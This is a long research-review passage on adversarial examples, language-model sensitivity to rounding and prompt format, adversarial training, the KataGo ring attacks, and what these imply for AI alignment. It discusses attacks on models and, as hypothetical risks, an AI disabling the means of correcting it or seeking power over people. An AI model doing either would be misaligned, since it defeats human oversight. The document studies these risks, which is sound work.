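Networks can also ignore differences that people consider important. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for such differences at each stage of a network. They started from random noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same values at a chosen layer as a real photograph. They call the result a model metamer, after the term for physically different colours that look the same to people. Every later layer responds in nearly the same way to both images, and the network gives them the same label.

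If the network ignored only what people ignore, people should recognise the metamer as the same kind of object. In a test with 16 categories, they usually did for metamers from early layers. For metamers from the last layers of ordinary networks, their accuracy was close to chance, and many of the images looked like noise. Training a network to rely less on texture made no difference.

Adversarial training made the metamers much easier for people to recognise, while training on random changes of the same size did not. Even so, people recognised late-layer metamers less well than real photographs for every network tested. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, robustness and recognisability were not significantly correlated (the correlation was 0.31). Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. The version that blurred its internal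 values before reducing their resolution had much more recognisable metamers.

Other networks also failed to recognise most of the metamers that people couldn't recognise. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems peculiar to that network, and adversarial training appears to remove some of these peculiarities.

### How both sets of results can hold

A network can pass the first kind of test and fail the others. For example, suppose each picture has a shape score s and a background score b, both +1 in photographs of cats and −1 in photographs of dogs. People answer "cat" when s is positive, and the network does so when s + b is positive. Both rules label every photograph correctly, even if each score changes by up to 0.5.

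An attacker with a larger budget would lower both scores of a cat photograph equally. Once they fall below zero, the network and people both classify the picture as a dog, much as in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment. But if s is 1 and b is −2, people classify the picture as a cat and the network classifies it as a dog. A second network that combined shape with a different cue might also classify it as a cat, which would make it one of Reznik and colleagues' controversial pictures. If s is −1 and b is 3, people see a dog, but the network's total is 2, the same as for a cat photograph, which makes the picture a metamer.

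Adversarial training controls a network's answers only within the budget around its training images. Gaziv and colleagues started from photographs and followed the network's gradient to test whether changes that affect the network also affect people. In the other two experiments, researchers looked anywhere in the space of images for ones that would reveal a difference between networks and people. Salvatore and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the perceptual manifolds they studied. Even for robust networks, the main directions of variation within a category's manifold match those of real photographs only slightly better than chance.

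The comparison with people is somewhat uneven because researchers can't search a person's visual system for weaknesses as thoroughly as a network's. Individual people may have peculiarities that no experiment has found yet. Feather and colleagues doubt that such peculiarities are unavoidable, because changes in training and design reduced them in networks.

Reznik and colleagues suggest training classifiers to model what the images in each class look like, as well as to tell the classes apart. This would give a network some guidance about images very unlike photographs. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, these classifiers predicted people's choices better than standard ones did, but it is not yet known whether they would on ImageNet.

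## Are language models sensitive in the same way?

A large language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that passes through the layers of a Transformer, the network design behind most current language models. The model outputs one logit for each token in its vocabulary, which may contain more than 150,000 tokens. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

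Text can't be changed as finely as pixel values, because the smallest possible edit is one character. Even a new comma adds an embedding, so an edit that looks trivial to a reader may be a large change to the network's input. Researchers also have no standard norm for measuring such edits, so they have to judge whether the meaning has stayed the same.

Unlike a typical image classifier, a language model applies the same layers for every token it writes, and each new token becomes part of its input. A small difference that changes one token early in a long answer can therefore change everything that follows.

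### Random sampling and server arithmetic

Chatbots often give different answers to the same question because the software picks each token at random, according to the probabilities that softmax gives. Before applying softmax, the software divides the logits by a setting called temperature. If the only two possible tokens have logits of 2 and 1, the software picks the more likely one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. At a temperature of 0, it always picks the token with the highest logit, so the same prompt should always produce the same text.

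In practice, a language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. In September 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reported that 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at that setting on Qwen3-235B, a large open model, produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

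These differences come from rounding errors, which depend on the order in which the computer adds numbers. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest order of additions depends on the batch's size. Thinking Machines found that a server given the same set of requests returns exactly the same results. But the number of other requests varies, and no single user can see or control it.

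The company fixed the problem by rewriting the main calculations so that they always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the fix increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option for SGLang, a program for running language models on servers.

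### How often rounding changes a token

A rounding error changes the text at temperature 0 only if the top two tokens are nearly tied. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such near-ties occur in three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At the typical position, the top two logits differed by 4 to 19, so the top token was at least 50 times as probable as the runner-up. But the margin was below 0.1 at about 1% of positions, and below 0.001 at about one in 10,000.

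They then ran the same prompts on three types of graphics processor, which add numbers in different orders. The table shows how far the margin typically shifted between two processors and the share of problems on which the text differed. The ranges in the last column cover the three models on four sets of maths and science questions.

| Arithmetic | Typical shift in the margin | Problems with different text |
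|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, the usual format | 0.063 | 31–100% |
| 32-bit | 0.00002–0.00004 | 0–0.51% |
| 32-bit, mostly in a fixed order | 0–0.000008 | 0–0.08% |

A short calculation accounts for most of this pattern. Suppose that 1% of positions have a margin below 0.1, and that these small margins are spread evenly. A shift of 0.063 is then large enough to matter at 0.63% of positions. Half of these shifts widen the lead of the token already ahead, so the chance of a change is 0.32% per token and about 96% over 1,000 tokens. With a shift of 0.00002, the chance over 1,000 tokens is only 0.1%. Ten times more precision makes changes ten times rarer, but only a fixed order of additions can rule them out, and Cooper and colleagues had not yet fixed the order in every part of the model.

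A language model can produce different text and still score about the same. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers, on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. On a set of 500 maths problems, the text differed between combinations for over 90% of the problems, but the standard deviation of the accuracy was only about one percentage point. On a harder set it was nine points, but that set has only 30 problems, so a single changed answer moves the score by more than three points. The standard deviation of answer length on the harder set was about 9,000 tokens, compared with about 200 for a model of similar size that doesn't write out long working.

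### Rounding errors inside the network

In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) followed tiny changes through the layers of two models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They added a change of length ε to the input embeddings in a chosen direction, measured how far the model's final internal state moved, and divided that distance by ε. They describe three regimes that depend on the size of the change.

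- In the stable regime, the change is so small that rounding removes it, and the output stays the same to the last bit. For Llama with 32-bit arithmetic, the largest such change averaged about 9 × 10⁻¹¹ across 4,096 directions.
- In the chaotic regime, the change is just large enough to survive. It alters the last digits of some numbers in the early layers, these alter others, and the difference spreads through the network. Islam and colleagues call this an avalanche. The ratio can become enormous, and it hardly depends on the direction of the change.
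- In the signal-dominated regime, the change is much larger than the rounding errors, and the ratio depends on direction in the way ordinary calculus predicts. They show this at ε = 0.1 but don't say where the regime begins.

In a series of tiny steps on 100 prompts from each of two collections, most steps had no effect on Llama's internal state, so the median ratio of the change in that state to the step size, ε, was zero. The average ratio was several million because the steps were so small, even though the internal state never moved further than 0.015. If any change that survives rounding moves the state by about 0.0001, for example, the ratio is a million when ε is 10⁻¹⁰ and a billion when ε is 10⁻¹³.

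In a chaotic system, a smaller starting difference leads to a proportionally smaller difference later on, until growth reaches its ceiling. Here the jump has roughly a fixed size, as it would if rounding noise caused it. An experiment by Islam and colleagues supports this explanation. For one prompt and direction, they measured a ratio above 900, but the value calculated with calculus was 615. When they averaged over 100 runs with slightly different inputs, the measured ratio fell to about 600. The excess came from rounding, and the underlying function is less sensitive than the first measurement suggested.

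Islam and colleagues also adjusted an input until the model's top two tokens were almost exactly tied, then tried a fine grid of changes no larger than about 10⁻⁸. The winning token differed in about 16% of pairs of neighbouring grid points, in a pattern like static. This shows how erratic the choice is at a tie, but not how often ties occur in ordinary text. They suggest that such instability causes many of the failures in systems where several language models work together, but they didn't test one.

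### Do the texts diverge chaotically?

In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially while the system stays within bounds. This seems to describe a language model writing a long answer better than it describes an image classifier, because the language model runs the same network repeatedly. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) looked for chaos in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters in *Chaos in reason*. They added a random change of length 0.00035 or 0.0004 to the embeddings of a prompt, let the model write at temperature 0, and compared the result with runs from slightly different starting points. At each new token, they recorded the final layer's internal state and measured the angle between the states of two runs. To estimate a Lyapunov exponent, they then tried to fit exponential growth to the differences.

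In about 90% of pairs, both runs began with the same tokens, and the distance between their internal states often shrank during this stretch, giving a negative exponent. Then one run produced a different token, the distance jumped, and the two texts soon had little in common. Exponential curves mostly fitted this pattern poorly, so Jaca and colleagues also counted the tokens before the first difference. They interpret the results as evidence of chaos, and also point to bounded internal states and to patterns over time that resemble those of known chaotic systems.

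The jumps are easier to explain as broken ties than as chaos. In a chaotic system, shrinking the initial difference delays the split only slightly. If differences grew by 1% per token, making them 3,500 times smaller would delay the split by only about 820 tokens, and reasoning models often write thousands. If near-ties are the cause, the same reduction should make splits 3,500 times rarer. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, moving from 16-bit to 32-bit arithmetic reduced the typical shift by roughly that factor, and differences in the text almost disappeared. Their formula, which assumes that the shifts don't grow as the answer gets longer, typically came within a factor of about 1.5 of the measured rates.

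Another experiment by Jaca and colleagues counts against chaos. They limited the model to a window of recent tokens. With windows of intermediate size, the altered prompt left the window before any token had changed, and the two runs stayed identical from then on. The difference lasted only while the altered prompt was in the window or after a token had changed. In a chaotic system, it would have survived in the internal state and kept growing.

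Their changes were also slightly smaller than the spacing between 16-bit numbers at the typical size of the model's internal values, so rounding may have affected the results. They followed whole answers in only one small model. Within a single pass through the network, differences grew in the early layers, levelled off and shrank near the end. In the middle layers, the size of the difference was almost exactly proportional to the size of the original change, much as in image classifiers.

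### Changes in wording and format

Rounding errors and random sampling can change a language model's answer to an identical prompt. The answer can also depend on details of the prompt that shouldn't matter. Sclar and colleagues drew attention to this in 2023 by changing only the spacing, capital letters and punctuation in prompts that contained worked examples. According to the 2026 review *EvalSafetyGap*, accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats for LLaMA-2-13B. For GPT-3.5, the largest gap was 56 points, but the median over 53 tasks was 6.4.

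In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 different characters as the separator between worked examples and changed nothing else. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the gap between the best and worst character was 18 to 29 points for three small open models and 46 points for GPT-4o. Making the model larger didn't narrow the gap, which on another test was 40 points for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and 29 points for one with 8 billion. However, picking the best and worst of 30 characters is a small search for bad cases. GPT-4o scored 33% with a question mark as the separator but averaged 69%, with a standard deviation of about 9 points.

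Some of these gaps reflect how researchers score the answers. In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) asked four older models the same questions with five sets of formatting instructions. The gap between the best and worst format averaged 76 points for Phi-4 and 2 points for Qwen-2.5-72B. When the instructions asked for JSON, a strict data format, Phi-4 usually put extra formatting marks before its answer, so the scoring program could read only 2.8% of its answers and counted the rest as wrong. This is a failure if another program has to read the output, but it doesn't show that the model would have answered a person differently.

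In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models with 12 versions of each prompt. On a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 points across the versions under the usual automatic scoring. The standard deviation fell to half a point when another language model judged whether each answer had the right meaning.

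Individual answers can change even when the average stays steady. When people checked a sample of the answers, the 12 versions of a question were answered either all correctly or all incorrectly for only 73% of the questions. For the other 27%, some versions were answered correctly and others incorrectly, although server arithmetic may have caused some of these differences. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found the same thing in four other models. A wording was rarely best or worst for every question, and on average 54% of the variation in results for individual questions came from the interaction between wording and question. As with image classifiers' errors on ordinary photographs, it is easier to predict how many mistakes a model will make than which ones.

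Newer models are still sensitive when a task is close to the limit of what they can do. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the same invented facts as plain text, prose, a table or text with headings and bullet points. With shorter documents, the models recalled nearly everything in every format. At 128,000 tokens, one model's accuracy differed by 48 points between formats. The best format for one model could be the worst for another. The models never invented a missing fact in 5,760 trials, but near their limits they often declined to answer.

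Even an accidental change to the prompt can alter a model's output. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 includes the current date. When Cooper and colleagues' tests ran past midnight, the date changed, and the model produced different text on different processors for up to 38% of problems. The outputs would have matched if the date had stayed the same. If the researchers hadn't checked the prompt, they might have blamed the hardware.

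### Making language models steadier

The simplest way to make a model less sensitive to wording is to train it on many phrasings of each instruction. But Sadrieh found that, for 57% of the weights, at least two phrasings pushed the weight in opposite directions during training, and averaging them cancelled about a fifth of the total push. Sadrieh's method keeps only the pushes in the majority direction for each weight. When training adjusted all of a model's weights, this nearly halved the variation between phrasings on individual questions, with little loss of accuracy. Other training methods raised average accuracy but did not reliably reduce this variation.

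Another approach is to leave the model unchanged, ask it the same question in several ways, and combine the answers. This resembles the vote in randomized smoothing, but there is no proof of how far the result can be trusted.

Adversarial training also works with language models, but searching for the worst possible text at every training step takes a lot of computation. Researchers therefore change the model's embeddings or internal states instead, using gradients to find the worst change, as they do with images. Xhonneux and colleagues changed the embeddings in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), and Sheshadri and colleagues changed the internal states in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024). Both methods made models more resistant to attacks that use ordinary text, although the changes made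 in training didn't correspond to any real text.

More computation at answer time can help too. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba and colleagues let OpenAI's o1 models reason for longer before answering. Attacks succeeded less often as reasoning grew longer, and in many cases they almost never succeeded, even without adversarial training. Longer reasoning helped less when the rules left it unclear whether a request was acceptable. Later in 2025, Wu and colleagues found a similar benefit in smaller open models in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*. However, longer reasoning made models less robust if the attacker had access to the reasoning. Deliberately built inputs can still change what safety-trained models do.

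Longer reasoning can make a model harder to mislead, but it can also make its exact text harder to reproduce, because rounding errors have more tokens to change.

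## What has been inferred from adversarial examples about AI alignment?

In *AI alignment topics*, the researcher Paul Christiano describes AI alignment as building AI systems that robustly advance human interests. Nobody can write those interests down as a formula, so most proposals rely on training. People supply examples or ratings, and gradient descent adjusts a network until it reproduces them. Image classifiers learn to recognise cats in much the same way. They get nearly every ordinary photograph right, but they misclassify adversarial examples. The worry is that a network trained to recognise good outcomes could make similar errors, and that a powerful AI system would act on them.

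### The exchange of 2018

Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (July 2018) summarised Paul Christiano's plan for building safe AI. Many copies of a trained assistant would work together on problems too hard for one, a new assistant would learn to do what the team did, and the cycle would repeat. Zhu listed worst-case guarantees, including resistance to adversarial inputs, among the plan's main open problems.

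Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in the comments. He expected gradient descent to produce a function that mostly matched what its trainers wanted but had "weird squiggles", like those that adversarial examples expose in image classifiers. The network would get some inputs wrong even though they looked typical of the training data. He also argued that an AI system that searches hard for ways to reach a goal produces unusual inputs for its own components, because any plan that achieves a difficult goal is odd compared with a random plan. He concluded that we can't assume a network trained to do X will keep doing X when a search like this produces its inputs.

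Yudkowsky also predicted that by the time anyone was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) with machine learning, nobody would have a competitive form of supervised learning by gradient descent without squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find. He added that no feasible amount of extra computing power would remove them. He said he was cheering on Ian Goodfellow, of the panda example, and would have recommended giving him a billion dollars if Goodfellow thought he could use it.

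Christiano guessed that classifying every altered version of a photograph correctly takes a larger network, and therefore more data, than classifying most photographs correctly. He thought adversarial training would probably work with enough of both, and asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

Christiano also thought squiggles were the lesser problem. If a system keeps generating strange inputs, its builders can keep training it on those inputs, and the errors should stay rare. Rare errors are dangerous only if one is irreversible, for example if the system disables the means of correcting it. He therefore hoped for a network that stays well clear of catastrophic actions, which doesn't require it to match human judgement exactly. He put the chance that alignment methods would scale up smoothly with AI at more than a third, and took Yudkowsky to be more than 90% sure that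 they wouldn't.

### Davis's case for repair

Six years later, the writer Zack M. Davis argued in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) that the evidence had moved somewhat in Christiano's favour. Attacks transfer between networks, and Ilyas and colleagues' experiments with mislabelled pictures suggest that networks use patterns that actually predict the label. On that account, the training method works well, and the fault is in the test, which did not specify which patterns the network should avoid.

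Part of Davis's evidence that training can correct this was Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST network, which stayed accurate until the L2 budget reached about 4. By then, PGD was making changes that a person would notice, such as removing part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4, or the middle of the left side of an 8 to make a 3. Davis gave even more weight to Gaziv and colleagues' finding that attacks on robust networks also change people's answers. He concluded that removing the squiggles may be feasible, perhaps with methods that take more computation, but said his judgement was inexpert.

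Both pieces of evidence are weaker than they look. Davis mentions in a footnote that attacks that don't use gradients could still fool networks like the MNIST one, so PGD's failure to find smaller changes doesn't show that none exist. Gaziv and colleagues started from photographs, but later experiments that searched more widely found many pictures on which robust networks and people disagree.

The idea that networks rely on useful patterns doesn't explain every error either. A sceptic offered to bet that an attacker could fool one network with a change that affected neither people nor a second network. Nakkiran had in effect already done this in 2019, with ten other networks instead of one. But such errors are a weak argument against adversarial training, because it penalises any error the training attack finds, whether or not other networks share it.

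### Objections from the comments

One commenter pointed out that adversarial training needs a list of permitted attacks. For images, researchers can limit how much each pixel may change, for example to 8/255. If the "attacker" is a superintelligent system rearranging the world to get a high score, it is hard to say which attacks the list should exclude.

Adversarial training also needs correct labels. Researchers assume that a slightly altered photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat, which gives them an unlimited supply of labelled examples. There is no similar rule for which changes to a situation leave it equally good. Asking people about each case would be slow, and their answers might be wrong, since some attacks affect people too. This seems to be the most serious objection, because a better training method would not supply the missing labels.

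The same commenter suspected that adversarial training teaches a network to rely less on particular features without fixing the underlying cause. This is partly supported by the fact that robust networks are less protected against kinds of change they were not trained on.

Another commenter doubted that every category has a boundary that a network could learn. Newton's method, which solves equations by repeatedly improving a guess, shows the difficulty. For an equation with three solutions, such as z³ = 1 in the complex numbers, the starting points that lead to each solution form regions whose borders are fractal, with detail at every scale. Near a border, an arbitrarily small change in the guess can lead to a different solution. The commenter thought a business plan's profitability might depend on its details in the same way. This wouldn't matter for most plans, but an adversary can pick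 the plans for which it does.

Davis replied that a boundary doesn't have to be smooth to be learnable, and that the failures come from the tools rather than the categories. The evidence favours Davis for photographs, since the classes in the standard collections are well separated, but the commenter may be right about the consequences of actions. Flips there would not be adversarial examples in the usual sense, because the true answer would change too.

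### How the predictions have fared

Yudkowsky's forecast has held so far. Several companies say they are trying to build AGI, and their methods rely on gradient descent. Yet attacks that stay within the usual limit on image changes still fool the best CIFAR-10 network on about a quarter of test images, and robust networks remain less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered photographs. But the forecast was fairly safe, because a single remaining error that a powerful intelligence could find would make it true.

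Christiano was right that robustness takes larger networks and more data, and both have raised robust accuracy a good deal. It is still unknown whether "enough" of them would solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolate that human-level robustness on CIFAR-10 would take far more computation than is feasible. If that is even roughly right, Yudkowsky's point about computing power is correct for current methods, though a better method could change the estimate. Neither prediction was about the rare catastrophic errors that worried Christiano most, and robust accuracy doesn't measure those.

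### Simple functions and intended functions

A more recent dispute concerned a counting argument. There are an enormous number of ways for a network to behave well in training, and most of them differ from what its builders intended. On this argument, nobody can tell which one training will produce, so it will probably be a bad one.

A critic who also considers advanced AI very dangerous replied that the count leaves out how training works. Many settings of a network's weights produce the same function, and simple functions correspond to far more settings than complicated ones. Gradient descent therefore tends to find a simple function that fits the data. In 2005, before there were results to learn from, it would have been reasonable to suspect that deep learning was inherently chaotic, with wildly different outcomes from run to run. The critic thought the real difficulty was knowing which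 training data would imply the intended behaviour.

Defenders of the original argument answered that a bias towards simple functions is only a tendency, and that the simplest function that fits the data may still be unintended. A function that is simple for a network may also look strange and complicated to people.

Research on adversarial examples supports part of each position. Networks trained from different random starts often make the same mistake on the same altered image, which would be unlikely if training were chaotic. But a learned function can be simple and predictable and still differ from the one people wanted. For Frei and colleagues' clusters, gradient descent finds a network with the same weakness as a simple linear rule, even though a robust network exists. The invented cat-and-dog classifier is also very simple, and its fragility follows directly from its weights.

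### A superhuman Go program

One of Davis's commenters suggested that if adversarial examples come from gaps in human-labelled data, a program that learns by playing against itself might not have them. The commenter also noted that KataGo, a Go program trained this way, appears to have them anyway.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely, and the player who controls more of the board wins. The Go program KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, and a tree search to explore how the game might continue. The number of "visits" measures how much KataGo searches for each move, and with 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best human players.

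In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the network's weights or gradients.

The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. A simple rule against early passing stopped this completely. A second attacker, trained against the corrected program with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before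 the capture.

Both attackers lose to human amateurs, so they aren't strong players in general. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring strategy from game records and used it without a computer's help to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones, an enormous advantage. In ordinary play, KataGo is still far ahead of people. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reported in July that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had beaten KataGo two games to one, but with a two-stone handicap in his favour. Shin said he couldn't be confident of doing so consistently.

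KataGo's developer responded to the attack by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two of their own against newly trained attackers. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness arose because convolutions process small areas of the board. The table shows how often ring attacks won. The 65% and 27% also appear in *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research organisation behind much of this work.

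| Program attacked | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
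| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation spent on the nine-round program, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. However, the nine-round program still couldn't handle new kinds of ring, even though people find the differences between them unimportant. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. It got the December 2023 KataGo program to give away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

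Go should be an easy case for robustness, because the rules determine the winner, the attacker can make only legal moves, and a program doesn't have to give up strength to become robust, since a perfect player would be both strong and robust. The results are therefore evidence against the hope that superhuman ability brings robustness. They are weaker evidence on whether robustness is achievable. Training against any fixed attack took little computation, and in the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough variety of attacks might work. They suspect that self-play causes the vulnerability, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to learn about rings.

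Later evidence is more limited. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that combining convolutions with a transformer reduced a network's rate of losses to the ring attack well below the initial average of 70.44%. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, says the former champion Ke Jie stated in August 2026 that people can now beat top Go programs by playing as if they were stupid, but it gives no win rates. The gap between strength and robustness also appears in the card game Legends of Code and Magic. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that closely matched programs were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them, though the researchers ran that test only once for each program.

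### Will an optimiser find the errors?

Adversarial examples show that a network makes errors on inputs close to ordinary ones. The distance from an ordinary input matters less for alignment, because a system that searches for the highest-scoring plan isn't limited to small changes to a familiar plan. It matters more whether the highest-scoring plans are good.

Suppose that a network rates plans from 0 to 10 and is wrong about only one in a million. Suppose also that it gives each of those bad plans a 10, more than it gives any good plan. A system that picks one plan at random will almost never pick a bad one. A system that rates 10 million random plans and carries out the best will have at least one bad plan to choose from with a probability of

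1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000 ≈ 99.995%,

and will then choose it. The network's error rate is the same in both cases. If it had given the bad plans a 5 instead, a thorough search would almost never choose them.

The argument therefore depends on errors scoring higher than correct answers. This can happen in image classifiers, as Salvatore and colleagues show with noise-like images classified as cats. But an attacker on an image classifier can set every pixel freely and follow the gradient, while a system acting in the world can bring about only some situations, which may not include those that produce the worst errors.

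The Go attackers had no gradients and could only make legal moves, but they found KataGo's errors because researchers trained them to, over a huge number of games. KataGo's own training had not exposed the weakness, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited it in the years when professionals were using the program. Ordinary use can evidently miss a serious error for a long time, while a search that is rewarded for exploiting such errors finds it. A system that maximises a learned score resembles the attackers, because it benefits from any mistake that raises the score.

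Some systems don't maximise a score. Davis cites Katja Grace's observation that image generators easily produce realistic faces, although nobody gave them a list of everything a face needs. These programs produce typical examples of what they learned from, and a learned function is most reliable on typical examples. A commenter replied that asking for a very rare kind of example amounts to optimisation. In some video games, random button presses would beat even the first boss less than once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. A model trained on a million random games has no wins in its training data, so nothing in that data constrains its answer if someone asks for a winning game.

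Christiano suggested training on whatever strange inputs the system produces, and Tseng and colleagues did something close to this over nine rounds. The program learned to beat each attacker it had met, at least when it could search, but a new attacker still beat it. In Go, the builders can lose a game and try again. For an AI system with real power, the method helps only if people can survive and notice the first serious error.

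### Image robustness as a small model of alignment

Stanislav Fort made the comparison with alignment explicit in the title of a 2024 essay, *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment*. There is a good case for the comparison, because in both problems people want a machine to match a judgement that they can make but can't write down, even on inputs unlike the training data. Vision is a convenient problem to practise on, because a person can check an answer at a glance, an attack takes little time and a failure harms nobody.

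Alignment researchers may also benefit from copying the field's habit of trying to break proposed defences. Fort's multi-scale defence, from the same year, looked strong until other researchers broke it. A method for aligning AI systems could look just as convincing in its inventors' tests and still be flawed, and it would take equally determined critics to find the flaws.

Solving the vision problem would still leave much of alignment unsolved. People nearly always agree on whether a picture shows a cat, but they often disagree about whether an outcome is good, and they may not understand a plan well enough to judge it. A system could also recognise good outcomes perfectly and pursue something else. Davis says in passing that having a concept of the right thing is necessary for doing it, but perhaps not sufficient.

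Alignment might be possible even if image models remain vulnerable to adversarial examples. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that image models are reliable enough for practical use even though they make mistakes no person would make, and that AI systems with motives unlike ours might likewise be safe enough. But the essay also calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives to stop an AI that is smarter than people from seeking power over them. In ordinary use, people rarely search for an image classifier's errors, but a system that plans by maximising a learned score would constantly search for errors in that score.
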